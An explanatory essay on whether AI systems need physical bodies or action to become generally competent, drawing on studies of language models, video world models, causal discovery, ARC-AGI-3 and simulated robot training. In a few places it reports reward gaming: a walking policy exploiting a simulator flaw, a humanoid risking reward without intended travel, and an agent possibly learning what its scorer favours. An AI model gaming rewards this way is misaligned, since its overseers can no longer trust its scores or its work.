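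A successful probe shows that a model contains some information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the model's internal numbers and see whether the output changes accordingly. It is fairly clear how a text-trained model could learn a map, since people tend to mention neighbouring towns together. Text is probably a poorer source for things people rarely write down, such as how hard to grip a wet plate.

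### What models know about smell and movement

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested how well models capture the sensory and motor aspects of ordinary words. The human ratings they used for comparison came from two existing collections. In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated 5,553 English words on features such as how pleasant or exciting they are. In the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated about 40,000 words on how much they experience each thing through six senses and through actions with five parts of the body. Xu and colleagues used the 4,442 words in both collections for the sensory and motor comparisons, and all the Glasgow words for the rest.

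Researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro nearly the same instructions as the human raters, four times each. On questions about senses and movement, the models kept replying that they had no body to experience anything with, so the researchers instead asked how much humans experience each thing.

GPT-3.5's ratings of how pleasant words are had a rank correlation of 0.90 with average human ratings, and GPT-4's had one of 0.93. Rank correlation is 1 when two raters put the words in the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated. Correlations were above 0.5 for most other features that don't involve the senses or movement, but significantly weaker for sensory and motor features.

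The researchers also checked whether each model agreed with individual people as closely as those people agreed with one another. The table counts the features on which they found no credible evidence that the model did worse.

| Kind of feature | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor, such as pleasantness and size (7 features) | 4 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Sensory (6 features) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
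| Motor (5 features) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4's results fit the paper's title poorly. On touch, vision and actions of the hand and arm, GPT-4 agreed with individual people more than people agreed with one another. Its correlation with average human ratings was 0.76 for touch, higher than the 0.64 for excitement, a non-sensory feature. A model's answers can resemble the average person's, and an average is usually closer to any one person than a second person is, so these results don't show that GPT-4 knows more about touch than people do. But three of the four models failed every sensory and motor comparison while the strongest passed six of eleven, so the gap between models and people may come partly from the weakness of some models rather than from the limits of text.

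GPT-4 and Gemini had also trained on images, and Xu and colleagues tested whether this explained their advantage over the text-only models. They measured how strongly people's ratings for each feature correlated with their ratings for vision. The correlation was 0.69 for how easily people can picture a thing, for example, but only 0.01 for taste. GPT-4 tended to improve more on GPT-3.5 for the more visual features, and this relationship accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement across features, compared with about 26% for Gemini's improvement on PaLM 2.

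However, GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in more than the addition of images, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of images is hard to isolate. They also report that DeepSeek-V3 performed comparably to GPT-4. DeepSeek trained that model on text, so images are evidently not the only way to reach GPT-4's level on this test.

The models were worst at movement. Xu and colleagues suggest this may be because people describe movements less often than sensations, or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. Only the second explanation supports the claim that AI systems need bodies, and we cannot tell from the ratings which is right. According to the researchers, human-like concepts appear to require considerable sensorimotor input, but partial access to the senses might be enough.

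The study's test measures something narrower than physical competence. Someone who has never smelled a rose can know that people experience roses mainly by sight and smell, and a model that rates "hammer" correctly may still be unable to predict what a hammer will do to a tile. The study also tested old systems, since the researchers collected the GPT ratings in May and June 2023.

### A child's eyes and the internet's text

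LeCun said that systems which manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). His case against relying on text is partly about quantity. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports his latest comparison between a language model and a child, made at the RAISE Summit in Paris. He put all the text on the internet at roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, which a person would need about 400,000 years to read, and said that a four-year-old has taken in about the same amount through vision alone.

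LeCun puts a large model's training text at about 30 trillion tokens, or about 9 × 10¹³ bytes at roughly three bytes per token. For a child, TeamDay's *Yann LeCun on AMI, World Models, and Why LLMs Aren't Enough*, a summary of an interview with him, gives 15,000 hours of vision at two megabytes per second, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes (15,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000). The Decoder gives the rate as 20 megabytes per second, but that would make the child's total about 10¹⁵ bytes, ten times the figure in The Decoder's own article.

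On these figures, the two totals are equal, so the amount of data cannot explain why a four-year-old understands things that a language model does not. The difference would have to come from what the data contain or how the child learns from them.

Bytes are also a poor measure of what anyone can learn. At LeCun's rate, a child who stares at a bedroom wall for a minute receives 120 million bytes and learns almost nothing. Most of what the child sees at each moment repeats the moment before, and only what the child could not have predicted is new information. Even unpredictable details can be useless, such as exactly how each leaf on a tree flutters. LeCun accepts that video is redundant, but argues that it contains a lot of evidence about how the world works. That is a better argument than the byte count because it concerns what text leaves out.

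Children learn to talk from far fewer words than language models train on. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on a Wellesley College website, calculates that a child who heard 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day would hear about 105 million words by the age of four, and calls this estimate absurdly high. A model that trains on 30 trillion tokens gets nearly 300,000 times as much language. Sight probably doesn't explain the difference, because people born blind also learn to talk and become competent without any of the visual data in LeCun's comparison. Their other senses may make up for it, as may the abilities evolution has given every child from birth.

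A computer can also be given video. TeamDay equates the child's 15,000 hours with the amount of video uploaded to YouTube in about 30 minutes. So the comparison, like his wider complaint about text, does not show that the learner needs a robot.

### Predicting video without predicting every pixel

LeCun wants to train world models largely on video. In his conversation with Manyika, he explains that a planner with such a model can specify a goal state and search for a sequence of actions that should lead to it.

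Yann LeCun thinks a system that learns from video should not try to predict every pixel. A language model can assign a probability to every token because its vocabulary is fairly small. But even a grey image of 16 by 16 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, can take 256²⁵⁶ forms, or about 10⁶¹⁶, so no program could list a probability for each. Much of the detail in a video also can't be predicted from earlier frames. LeCun compares leaving out such detail to using the gas law *PV* = *nRT*, which predicts a gas's pressure from its volume, temperature and quantity while ignoring where each molecule is.

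French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* quotes Yann LeCun as saying that "The very idea of a generative model does not work in the real world." That is too strong a conclusion to draw from the number of possible futures. Without listing the probabilities of all of them, a generator can produce one plausible future, which may be good enough for planning. LeCun's argument does give a reason to expect that a system will waste effort if it must predict every detail correctly, down to each leaf.

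LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, describes a version trained on video. The training program hides patches of a clip, and a network called the encoder turns the rest into lists of numbers. A second network, the predictor, estimates the numbers for the hidden patches. Training reduces ‖*P*(*E*(*x*)) − *Ē*(*y*)‖₁, the total absolute difference between the predicted and target numbers for those patches. Here *x* is the clip with patches missing, *y* is the complete clip, *E* is the encoder, *P* is the predictor, and *Ē* is a slowly updated copy of the encoder that supplies the targets.

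Without that copy, the encoder could end up turning every video into the same numbers. The system would then predict perfectly but learn nothing. To help prevent this collapse, training does not adjust *Ē* directly to reduce the error.

V-JEPA 2 trained on more than one million hours of internet video, at least 66 times the waking hours of the four-year-old in LeCun's comparison. It reached 77.3% accuracy on a test of recognising motions, and it beat the previous best model by 44% in relative terms on a test of anticipating people's next actions in a kitchen. However, an hour of its training video may not be equivalent to an hour of a child's experience, because what a child sees is continuous and follows her own gaze, while V-JEPA 2 learned from short clips that other people had filmed.

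Increasing the training collection from 2 million to 22 million videos and images raised average accuracy on six recognition tests by only one percentage point. In a separate comparison, selecting suitable scenes from a large YouTube collection gave accuracy 1.4 points higher than using the collection unselected. These results are consistent with the quantity of video being a poor guide to its value for training. However, the tests measure recognition, on which accuracy was already high, so they may understate what more video adds to physical understanding.

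### From watching to moving an arm

Internet video shows what happens but does not record the motor commands that would make a robot do it. Assran and colleagues therefore added a second stage, using less than 62 hours of robot video from a public dataset called Droid, along with records of the robot's actions. That is about one hour of robot data for every 16,000 hours of ordinary video. They froze the encoder and trained a new network of 300 million adjustable numbers to predict the next frame's representation from earlier frames and actions.

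V-JEPA 2-AC controlled robot arms in two laboratories where its developers had collected no training data. A person supplies an image of the goal. The planner searches for movements whose predicted result resembles that image, and plans again as the arm moves. With a single ordinary camera, the system could grasp unfamiliar objects, and pick them up and place them elsewhere, with no training for those tasks. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, presents this approach as part of a shift from reconstructing every detail to learning which aspects of the future are predictable.

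V-JEPA 2-AC is useful evidence against the strong claim that AI systems need robot bodies to become generally competent, because what it learned transferred to physical arms it had never controlled. But its training included 62 hours of recordings that robots had to make. The tasks were also simple, and people supplied the intermediate goals, so the results fall far short of general competence at physical work.

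Models score lower on tests of physical reasoning than on tests of recognition. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model to answer questions about videos. The combined system scored 84.0% on PerceptionTest, but only 40.3% on TOMATO, which tests reasoning about events over time, and 44.5% on MVP, which uses pairs of nearly identical videos. A model gets credit on MVP only if it answers the question correctly for both videos, so guessing between two answers each time would score 25%. All three scores were the best for systems of that size in 2025.

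At the 2026 summit, LeCun said the video models at his company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, can already spot physically impossible events. A video model can do this without anyone explaining the laws of physics, because when an object vanishes behind a screen, what happens differs sharply from what the model predicted. The Next Web's report calls this ability common sense but gives no scores. Noticing that a ball has vanished is also easier than working out how to get one from behind a cupboard.

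### Copying people or learning about the world

Sergey Levine, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder of the company Physical Intelligence, thinks language models took a shortcut. In *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025), he asks why predicting text has produced much more capable systems than predicting video. The title refers to Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall and take them for the real world.

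Levine suggests that language models acquire their abilities by observing what human minds produce and copying how those minds work, not because their simple training method resembles the way people learn. He calls this an "incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". People work out which objects, causes and categories matter before they write about them. A model trained on their writing can therefore copy some of their representations without discovering how to form them from experience, while a model trained on video has to discover this itself.

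The explanation fits the record of video models so far, but it is hard to test because a model that copies human knowledge well may give the same answers as one that learned independently. Whether the knowledge is copied also matters less for competence than it might seem, since people get much of their knowledge second-hand too. A model that relied on copying would struggle with things people had no knowledge of, such as a new material that nobody has handled or described.

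Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hypothesize that very different AI models, including language and vision models, are converging on a shared representation of the world behind their data, according to Quanta Magazine. If a network trained on photographs and one trained on sentences treat the same things as similar, the language model has probably learned some of the world's structure and not only human habits of thought. However, people chose what to photograph as well as what to write, so the two sources are not fully independent.

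Levine also sees some use in copied knowledge. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Levine says that a language model can sensibly guess what will happen if someone walks past a slippery-floor sign, which no self-driving car could have done in 2009. His company builds its robot policies on models that have already learned from text and images.

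He thinks that robots could make video easier to learn from. A camera pointing out of a window records clouds, water, cars and pedestrians, and a system that tries to predict all of it has no reason to concentrate on the people, whereas a robot with a job to do would. He says that someone watching recordings of sport for a year would learn far more if they knew from the start that they would have to play tennis. Patel said a researcher at Google DeepMind had told him that training on images and video doesn't seem to make models much better at text tasks, which is at odds with Brin's remark that practice on one kind of problem helps with others.

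Levine's tennis example is a good argument that a learner benefits from having a goal before it watches. A robot is one way to provide the goal, but a program could also watch tennis to learn to play it in a simulator, or watch a machine to answer an engineer's questions about it. Levine himself says that embodied learning would not solve everything. He expects robots to make other data more useful, and his colleagues have already found that adding web data to a robot's training also helps the robot cope with new situations.

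## Does learning cause and effect require acting on the world?

The action claim is that a learner has to intervene to find out what causes what, because a video can't show what would have happened if someone had done something else.

Suppose a factory's records show that a valve is open half the time and a pump runs half the time. They match 80% of the time, meaning that the valve is open while the pump runs or closed while the pump is off.

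| | Pump running | Pump stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Valve open | 40% | 10% |
| Valve closed | 10% | 40% |

One engineer thinks the valve controls the pump. If the valve is open half the time and makes the pump run for 80% of that time, then the valve is open with the pump running 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the time, as in the table. Her colleague thinks the pump controls the valve, and the same calculation with the roles swapped gives the same table. Ten more years of records would make the percentages more precise but wouldn't help decide who is right.

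They could settle the argument by clamping the valve open. If she is right, the pump will run 80% of the time. If he is right, it will still run 50% of the time. Twenty separate trials would usually be enough to tell, since a pump that runs half the time has only about a 0.6% chance of running in 16 or more of them.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(*X* = 1) for setting *X* to 1, as opposed to observing that it is 1. If *X* is the valve and *Y* is the pump, both engineers accept that P(*Y* = 1 | *X* = 1) is 0.8. They disagree about P(*Y* = 1 | do(*X* = 1)), which is 0.8 on her theory and 0.5 on his.

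A third possibility is that a hidden timer controls both, moving the valve every time and the pump 80% of the time, which would produce the same table. Clamping the valve would then leave the pump at 50%, as the colleague predicts. To tell his theory from the timer, they would have to force the pump to run and see whether the valve followed.

### When watching is enough, and how many experiments it takes otherwise

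Some causes do leave a recognisable pattern in observations, so an observer can identify them without acting on anything. Suppose that either of two unrelated switches can set off an alarm. Normally, an observer cannot infer the position of one switch from the position of the other. But if the alarm is ringing and the first switch is off, the second must be on. When two unrelated things become related like this once we take account of a third, and there are no hidden causes, both of them must affect the third.

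Most patterns are less helpful. If a thermostat controls a boiler and the boiler heats a radiator, the thermostat and radiator are related only through the boiler. The same would be true if the influence ran the other way, or if the boiler controlled both. From these relationships alone, an observer can narrow the possibilities to these three but can't tell which is right. Timing can rule out some of them, because an effect doesn't come before its cause. But a hidden timer could move a valve first and a pump a second later, without the valve affecting the pump.

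*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) works out how many experiments it takes to find all the causal relations among *N* variables. In each experiment, the investigator chooses some of the variables, sets them at random and records the values of the others. Setting a variable at random disconnects it from whatever normally controls it, so anything that still varies with it must be affected by it.

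If the investigator can randomise only one variable at a time, *N* − 1 experiments are enough for *N* variables when *N* is greater than two. If she can randomise any number at once, log₂(*N*) + 1 are enough, rounded down to a whole number. In both cases, some structures require that many. For eight variables the totals are seven and four, and for 1,024 variables they are 1,023 and 11. An investigator who could randomise at most 16 of the 1,024 at once would need up to 191 experiments.

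The second total is so small because one experiment can test many pairs of variables. To find the direction of a link between two variables, the investigator must randomise one and leave the other alone. With eight variables, she could number them in binary from 000 to 111 and run three experiments, randomising first the variables with a 1 in the first place, then those with a 1 in the second, then those with a 1 in the third. Any two of the numbers differ in at least one place, so for every pair, at least one experiment randomises one variable and not the other. In the fourth experiment she randomises nothing and only observes, which shows her which pairs are linked. The two engineers had already made these observations, so if they could rule out a hidden timer, they needed only one intervention.

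Eberhardt and colleagues assume no hidden common causes, no feedback loops, and no false links created by the choice of data. They also assume that the investigator knows exactly which variables are independent, which in practice takes a lot of data. Real factories and ecosystems are full of feedback, so the totals are a guide to how the work grows under good conditions. But the proofs don't depend on who does the experiments. A learner that reads an accurate report of all four experiments has the same evidence as the person who ran them.

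### Learning to experiment from recordings

Old reports are less useful when a learner meets a machine that nobody has tested, because the learner then has to know how to run an experiment itself. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a system could learn to experiment from recordings of past experiments, much as a person might become a scientist by reading about them.

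In their simplest test, five variables, A to E, affected one another in a pattern that changed each time. An expert program first set each variable in turn and observed the effects. It was then told to make one variable as large as possible, and worked out which variable to set. The researchers trained a neural network to copy the expert's recorded choices, so the network never chose an experiment during training. They also left out of training every pattern in which D affected E, even indirectly.

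The researchers then tested the network on patterns in which E depended most strongly on D. The network ran its own experiments, found the connection and earned nearly the maximum reward. Its choices were closer to the expert's than to those of four simpler rules, two of which used only correlations. In a version with ten variables, of which five mattered at a time, it learned to experiment only on those five, even when it had never seen that particular set.

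The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. It played a written game in which one of three features (colour, shape or texture) determined which object earned a reward, and the player could change an object's features to find out which one mattered. After four worked examples in which the answer was always one of two features, Chinchilla could discover when the answer was the third. It managed this only when the examples included explanations and reasoning, and the researchers had selected examples that worked well.

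Pearl argued that a system that only fits observed data can learn associations but can't reason about actions or experiments. Lampinen and colleagues reply that "Passive data is not necessarily strictly observational." The internet contains scientific articles and accounts of people fixing software, which record what someone changed and what happened next. A system trained passively on this text therefore receives data about interventions that other people made.

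Their network still had to act during the test, and follow-up experiments confirmed that watching was not enough. So a system can learn how to experiment without experimenting, but someone has to intervene to find the causes in a new case. The tests were also simpler than most real investigations, because the systems the network investigated had few variables and no feedback. It could also copy an almost unlimited supply of expert choices, whereas people who write about their experiments online are often less competent than those experts. Lampinen and colleagues expect systems that also practise for themselves to develop more robust strategies.

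### What a capable agent must have learned

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to reach a sufficiently wide range of goals must have learned to predict the effects of its actions, however it was trained.

The theorem has several conditions. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. It can get from any state to any other and has at least two actions to choose from. An action leads from one state to another with a probability *P* that never changes. The agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances, and its goals can involve up to *n* steps in sequence, where *n* is more than one. For each goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Anyone who can query the agent's choices can then calculate an estimate *P̂* of each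 probability, with an error no greater than

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an action that works half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 when *n* is 11 and 0.07 when *n* is 101. An agent that succeeds at longer tasks must therefore have a more accurate model of its environment.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals that it can't achieve together. For example, one goal might be to make an action work more than *r* times in *n* attempts, and the other to make it work *r* times or fewer. A good agent will pursue the goal it is more likely to achieve, so the value of *r* at which it switches goals indicates how often the action works.

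An agent whose goals all concern the next step does not need a world model. This may be why Brooks's robots could do so much without one. Herbert could react to each can as it found it, and it did not have to pursue a wide range of distant goals. Richens and colleagues conclude that Brooks's approach cannot produce a general agent unless the agent learns a model implicitly.

Their result concerns what an agent has learned, so it does not favour learning in a body over learning on a computer. In their experiment, they generated an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions, and trained an agent on a record of randomly chosen moves. They could recover a fairly accurate model of the environment from the agent's choices, even though the agent failed completely at some goals. The proof assumes that the agent sees everything relevant, which a robot in a kitchen does not. *General Agents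 Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment.

A model that is good enough for reaching goals can still leave the engineers' question open. Richens and colleagues note that if two variables change in the same time step, almost any set of transition probabilities fits both "*X* causes *Y*" and "*Y* causes *X*". An agent could run the factory perfectly under its usual controls without knowing which was true. If someone disconnected the pump, however, the agent would need to know. An earlier theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt shows that agents which adapt to enough such changes must have learned a causal model. General competence includes coping with these changes, so the earlier theorem is a better argument for the action claim than the theorem about goals.

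### Acting without a body

Changing a line of code is also an intervention, and its effects are easier to isolate than those of clamping a valve, because a programmer can restart a program from exactly the same state, which no one can do with a river.

A learner can also find out about cause and effect by questioning people. If it asks a mechanic what happens when a valve sticks open, it gets the result of an intervention someone else has seen. Unlike a passive reader, it can choose the question that would best distinguish between its theories. This method is limited to what people have observed, so if no mechanic has seen the valve stick open, someone will have to test it.

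Researchers have built many software tests of learning by acting. *DiG-bench* (2026), a test of discovery in games, describes several others. In FalsifyBench, a language model has to find a hidden rule by proposing cases, including some that could prove its guess wrong. In SciGym, a model designs experiments on simulated biological systems.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of 135 games in which players must work out the controls, the rules and even the aim by playing. Each game is a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares, without words, numbers or familiar symbols. Players have a few keys, and in some games can also click on a square. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only the games that at least two of them completed.

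If a person typically completes a level in *h* actions and an AI takes *a*, the AI scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap slightly above 1. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Thinking between moves doesn't lower the score, so it measures how much a system learns from each intervention.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Harness that keeps earlier reasoning |
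|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March, rescored in April | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Opus 4.6 had the highest score at release after the April rescoring. In March, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best published score, 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. At that time, the foundation compared systems with the second-best of ten people. It later used a player nearer the middle, an easier standard.

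The last two columns differ in the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. A model in the Standard harness is like an experimenter who forgets her reasoning after each measurement and has only her notebook. Astra's two scores date from the same day, so the difference between them doesn't show progress over time. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a widely repeated comparison of 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% mixed the two tests.

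With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. In a separate setup that let it run code, it played a maze game with moving guards and wrote its own programs to find routes, model the patrols, and check its predictions against what happened in the game. This is close to how a scientist works, though the game is far simpler than most things scientists study.

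Developers may have trained recent models on similar puzzles, which could inflate these scores. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the games' format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 showed a much smaller improvement over the previous version, Opus 4.8, and did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. There is no proof that Anthropic targeted the test, but the Witness results suggest that high ARC-AGI-3 scores overstate how well a model copes with unfamiliar rules in general.

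*DiG-bench* raises another doubt, suggesting that the rules are fairly simple and that part of the difficulty is seeing what is on the grid. The ARC Prize Foundation disagrees that seeing the grid is a problem. Opus 4.6 scored zero on one game without help and 97.1% with a hand-built harness, so it could evidently read the grid well enough. With the same harness, the model still scored zero on another game, which suggests that the harness's builders had supplied much of the strategy for the first.

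The games are also deterministic, as ARC Prize acknowledges, so the same key pressed in the same situation always has the same effect. A player can learn that effect from one press, whereas the engineers needed about twenty trials with their noisy pump. The games also have fixed aims. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra's results make it an AGI. Still, in six months the best systems went from almost total failure to matching people at discovering unfamiliar rules through action, and every action was virtual. That makes it hard to argue that a system needs a physical body to learn causes, though what it learns from simulated physics depends on the simulation's accuracy.

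### The "Era of Experience"

The best-known recent case for learning by acting is the 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience" by David Silver, who worked on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. They argue that AI will move beyond learning only from human data. According to Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), a page about a talk by Sutton, systems in this era will learn autonomously "through their own interactions and observations". Such interactions and observations resemble the "other experience" that Turing left out of his 1950 plan.

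Little in this proposal requires robots, because a program can also act and learn from the results. *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* (Crouse, 2025) reports that the essay builds on AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves mathematical theorems. AlphaProof attempts proofs in a formal language and software checks whether each one is valid, so it gets a great deal of experience without any contact with the physical world. VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web* describes systems that gather data by "interacting with the world", but as its title suggests, much of that world is online.

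Silver and Sutton are also aiming for more than general competence. They present experience as the path to superhuman intelligence, and a system that only copies people might struggle to surpass them. But a system could fall well short of superhuman intelligence and still be as competent as a person across many fields.

Their approach does make the slowness of physical trials matter more. A proof checker can return a result almost at once, but a trial of a new crop takes a growing season however fast the computer is. Richens and colleagues expect that agents will have to learn partly on the job wherever nobody can model the environment accurately beforehand, and that the speed of the environment will limit how quickly they learn.

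## Can simulated worlds take the place of physical ones?

Engineers often train a robot in simulation to avoid slow physical trials. They then copy the skill to a physical robot, a step they call sim-to-real transfer. Robots can already learn to cross difficult terrain in simulation, which matters because crossing such terrain is one of the things that, under the strong claim, robots are expected to do in order to learn.

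### Learning to walk in a physics engine

A physics engine is a program that calculates how objects move, using equations that programmers wrote. In each short time step Δt, it adds up the forces on each part of a simulated robot to get a total force *F*, changes the part's velocity by (*F*/*m*)Δt, where *m* is the part's mass, and moves the part accordingly. It also calculates where the robot's feet touch the ground and how hard the ground pushes back. A policy sends commands to the robot's simulated motors, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to earn more reward.

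Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, trained a controller for the four-legged robot ANYmal in this way. Their program generated random rough ground, with slopes, steps and four kinds of stairs, and commanded the robot to move at random speeds in random directions. The main reward was for following these commands. If the command was to walk forward at 1 metre per second, a robot moving forward at *v* metres per second earned exp(−(*v* − 1)²) at each moment, or 1 if it went faster than commanded. Standing still earned 0.37, and moving at half speed earned 0.78. Smaller terms discouraged slipping feet, knocks to the knees and violent joint movements.

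No simulation matches a physical robot exactly, so the researchers varied the simulated conditions to keep the policy from relying on any one set. They changed the masses of the body and legs, pushed the robot, and sometimes made its feet slippery. Training looks for the policy with the highest average reward across a range of conditions, rather than the best policy for one set. The policy should then work on the physical robot as long as the robot's actual conditions, which nobody knows exactly, are near that range.

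A teacher policy first learned with information no real robot has, including the exact shape of the ground and the friction under each foot. A student policy then learned to copy the teacher using only what a physical robot could sense, which was the state of its own body and a rough map of the ground's height. The researchers added errors to this map. The errors were ordinary in 60% of attempts, large offsets in 30%, and noise that made the map useless in 10%. The student also had to estimate the information that only the teacher received. It learned to use the map when it was accurate and to rely on sensing its own body otherwise.

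A policy can also learn to exploit mistakes in its simulator. At one point, Miki and colleagues' simulated stairs had slightly slanted risers, and the policy learned to use the slant, so it transferred poorly to the physical robot. They rebuilt the simulated stairs out of boxes with vertical sides.

### A hike on the Etzel

The researchers put the finished controller on a physical ANYmal without further training and took the robot to the Etzel, a mountain in Switzerland. The route was a 2.2 km loop with 120 metres of climbing, slopes of up to 38%, wet rock and tree roots. The robot reached the summit in 31 minutes, compared with the 35 listed for walkers on the official sign. It finished the loop in 78 minutes, two more than a hiking planner's estimate. It never fell, and it stopped only so that people could reattach a shoe and change its batteries.

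An earlier controller by Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, had also learned in simulation, but it sensed only the robot's own body. Miki and colleagues compared it with their new controller on wooden steps, with ten attempts at each height. The earlier controller began to fail at 20 cm, while the new one reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 cm. When the new controller failed at or below that height, it usually dodged sideways around the step instead of falling. It also walked twice as fast on flat ground because, as *Recent Approaches for Perceptive Legged Locomotion* (2022) explains, it could check that the ground was flat.

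The controller coped with snow and undergrowth even though its training simulated them only by adding errors to the height map. When the researchers put a foam block in its path, the robot prepared to step on it as if it were solid, then lowered its estimate of the ground's height as its foot sank. On a slippery platform, it detected the low friction and stepped faster to keep its balance. Evidently, a simulator doesn't have to be accurate in every respect if the policy learns to correct its own errors.

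The skill is narrow, however. The controller walks at the speed and in the direction it is given, so it has not learned to choose where to go. It treats the ground as continuing behind whatever blocks its view, so it might step off a cliff. It also cannot free a leg from a narrow hole or climb onto a high ledge, which would take movements very different from walking.

Researchers have since moved similar skills to humanoid robots, which must balance on two feet. *Gait-Adaptive Perceptive Humanoid Locomotion with Real-Time Under-Base Terrain Reconstruction* (2025) describes Oli, a full-sized humanoid whose controller learned in simulation and ran on the robot without retuning for each task. Oli climbed 20 cm stairs, stepped over a 46 cm gap and crossed loose gravel. It also turned around on a spiral staircase, which its training had not included. In *Hiking in the Wild* (2026), researchers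 used reinforcement learning to train a Unitree G1 humanoid to run over complex terrain at up to 2.5 metres per second, about twice ANYmal's walking speed. They had to choose its practice targets carefully so that it didn't learn to collect reward without travelling as intended. A top speed and a list of obstacles are weaker evidence than a whole hike with a count of falls, because they don't show how often a robot fails.

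These results count against the strong claim. ANYmal's controller did not need to learn on a mountain, or in a physical body at all.

### Simulators that learn from video

A physics engine can only include what someone has programmed into it. A learned simulator is a world model trained on a lot of video, and it generates each new frame from the earlier ones and the user's latest action. In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) describe one from Google DeepMind that turns a written description into a scene someone can move through at 24 frames per second. They call such models a stepping stone to AGI because agents could practise in an unlimited variety of simulated worlds. Genie 3's scenes stayed largely consistent for a few minutes, and its visual memory went back about one minute. Agents could do little in the scenes except move around, and the model had trouble simulating interactions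 between several characters.

*SIMA 2* (Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent that acts in simulated worlds. The team trained a small version of Google's Gemini model on recordings of people playing 3D video games, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The agent receives only the screen image and responds with key presses and mouse movements, as a human player would. In the games it was trained on, it succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and nearly as often as experienced players.

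Without this training, the small Gemini model succeeded at 3.2% of the tasks and a larger one at 7.0%, even after the team had carefully refined the models' instructions. Learning from text, images and video had not taught these models to act, even in a video game. This supports the action claim, at least for models of that generation, but the experience that improved performance was entirely virtual.

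The agent also did fairly well in games it had never played. In Minecraft, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories. People new to the game succeeded at about 19% of a sample of the tasks on their first try, but the SIMA Team warns against comparing the two results directly, because people tended to run out of time while the agent tended to explore badly.

SIMA 2 then practised without human examples. One Gemini model set it tasks, and another watched its attempts and scored them from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. In ASKA, a Viking survival game, the agent passed fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks at first and all of them by the end. The team repeated the method inside Genie 3. After practising in generated city scenes, the agent scored higher on most tasks in generated natural scenes it had not practised in.

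It had therefore improved by acting in a world generated by a neural network. But most of the Genie 3 tasks involved finding the way to something, and the same kind of Gemini score served as both the reward and the measure of success, so some of the improvement could come from learning what the scoring model rates highly. The ASKA result has better support, because the team also took a version of the agent that had practised by itself and guided it through the game, and it built a shelter within an hour.

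SIMA 2 scored 8.4% lower than the original Gemini model on a coding test, 15.4% lower on a mathematics test and 19.5% lower on a science test. The SIMA Team considers these losses modest. They are poor evidence that acting in a world harms reasoning, since models often lose old abilities when engineers retrain them on very different data. But the scores are no evidence that practice in a simulated body makes a model more generally competent.

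Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, tested whether an agent could learn a long task in Minecraft without interacting with the real game. Their system, Dreamer 4, first trained a world model to predict the game from 2,541 hours of human play. It then learned to predict the players' actions and whether they had completed a task. Finally, its policy practised inside the world model's predictions. The system judged a situation by estimating the sum of future rewards, multiplying each by 0.997 for every step of delay. A reward 1,000 steps away (50 seconds of play) therefore counted for about 5% of its full value.

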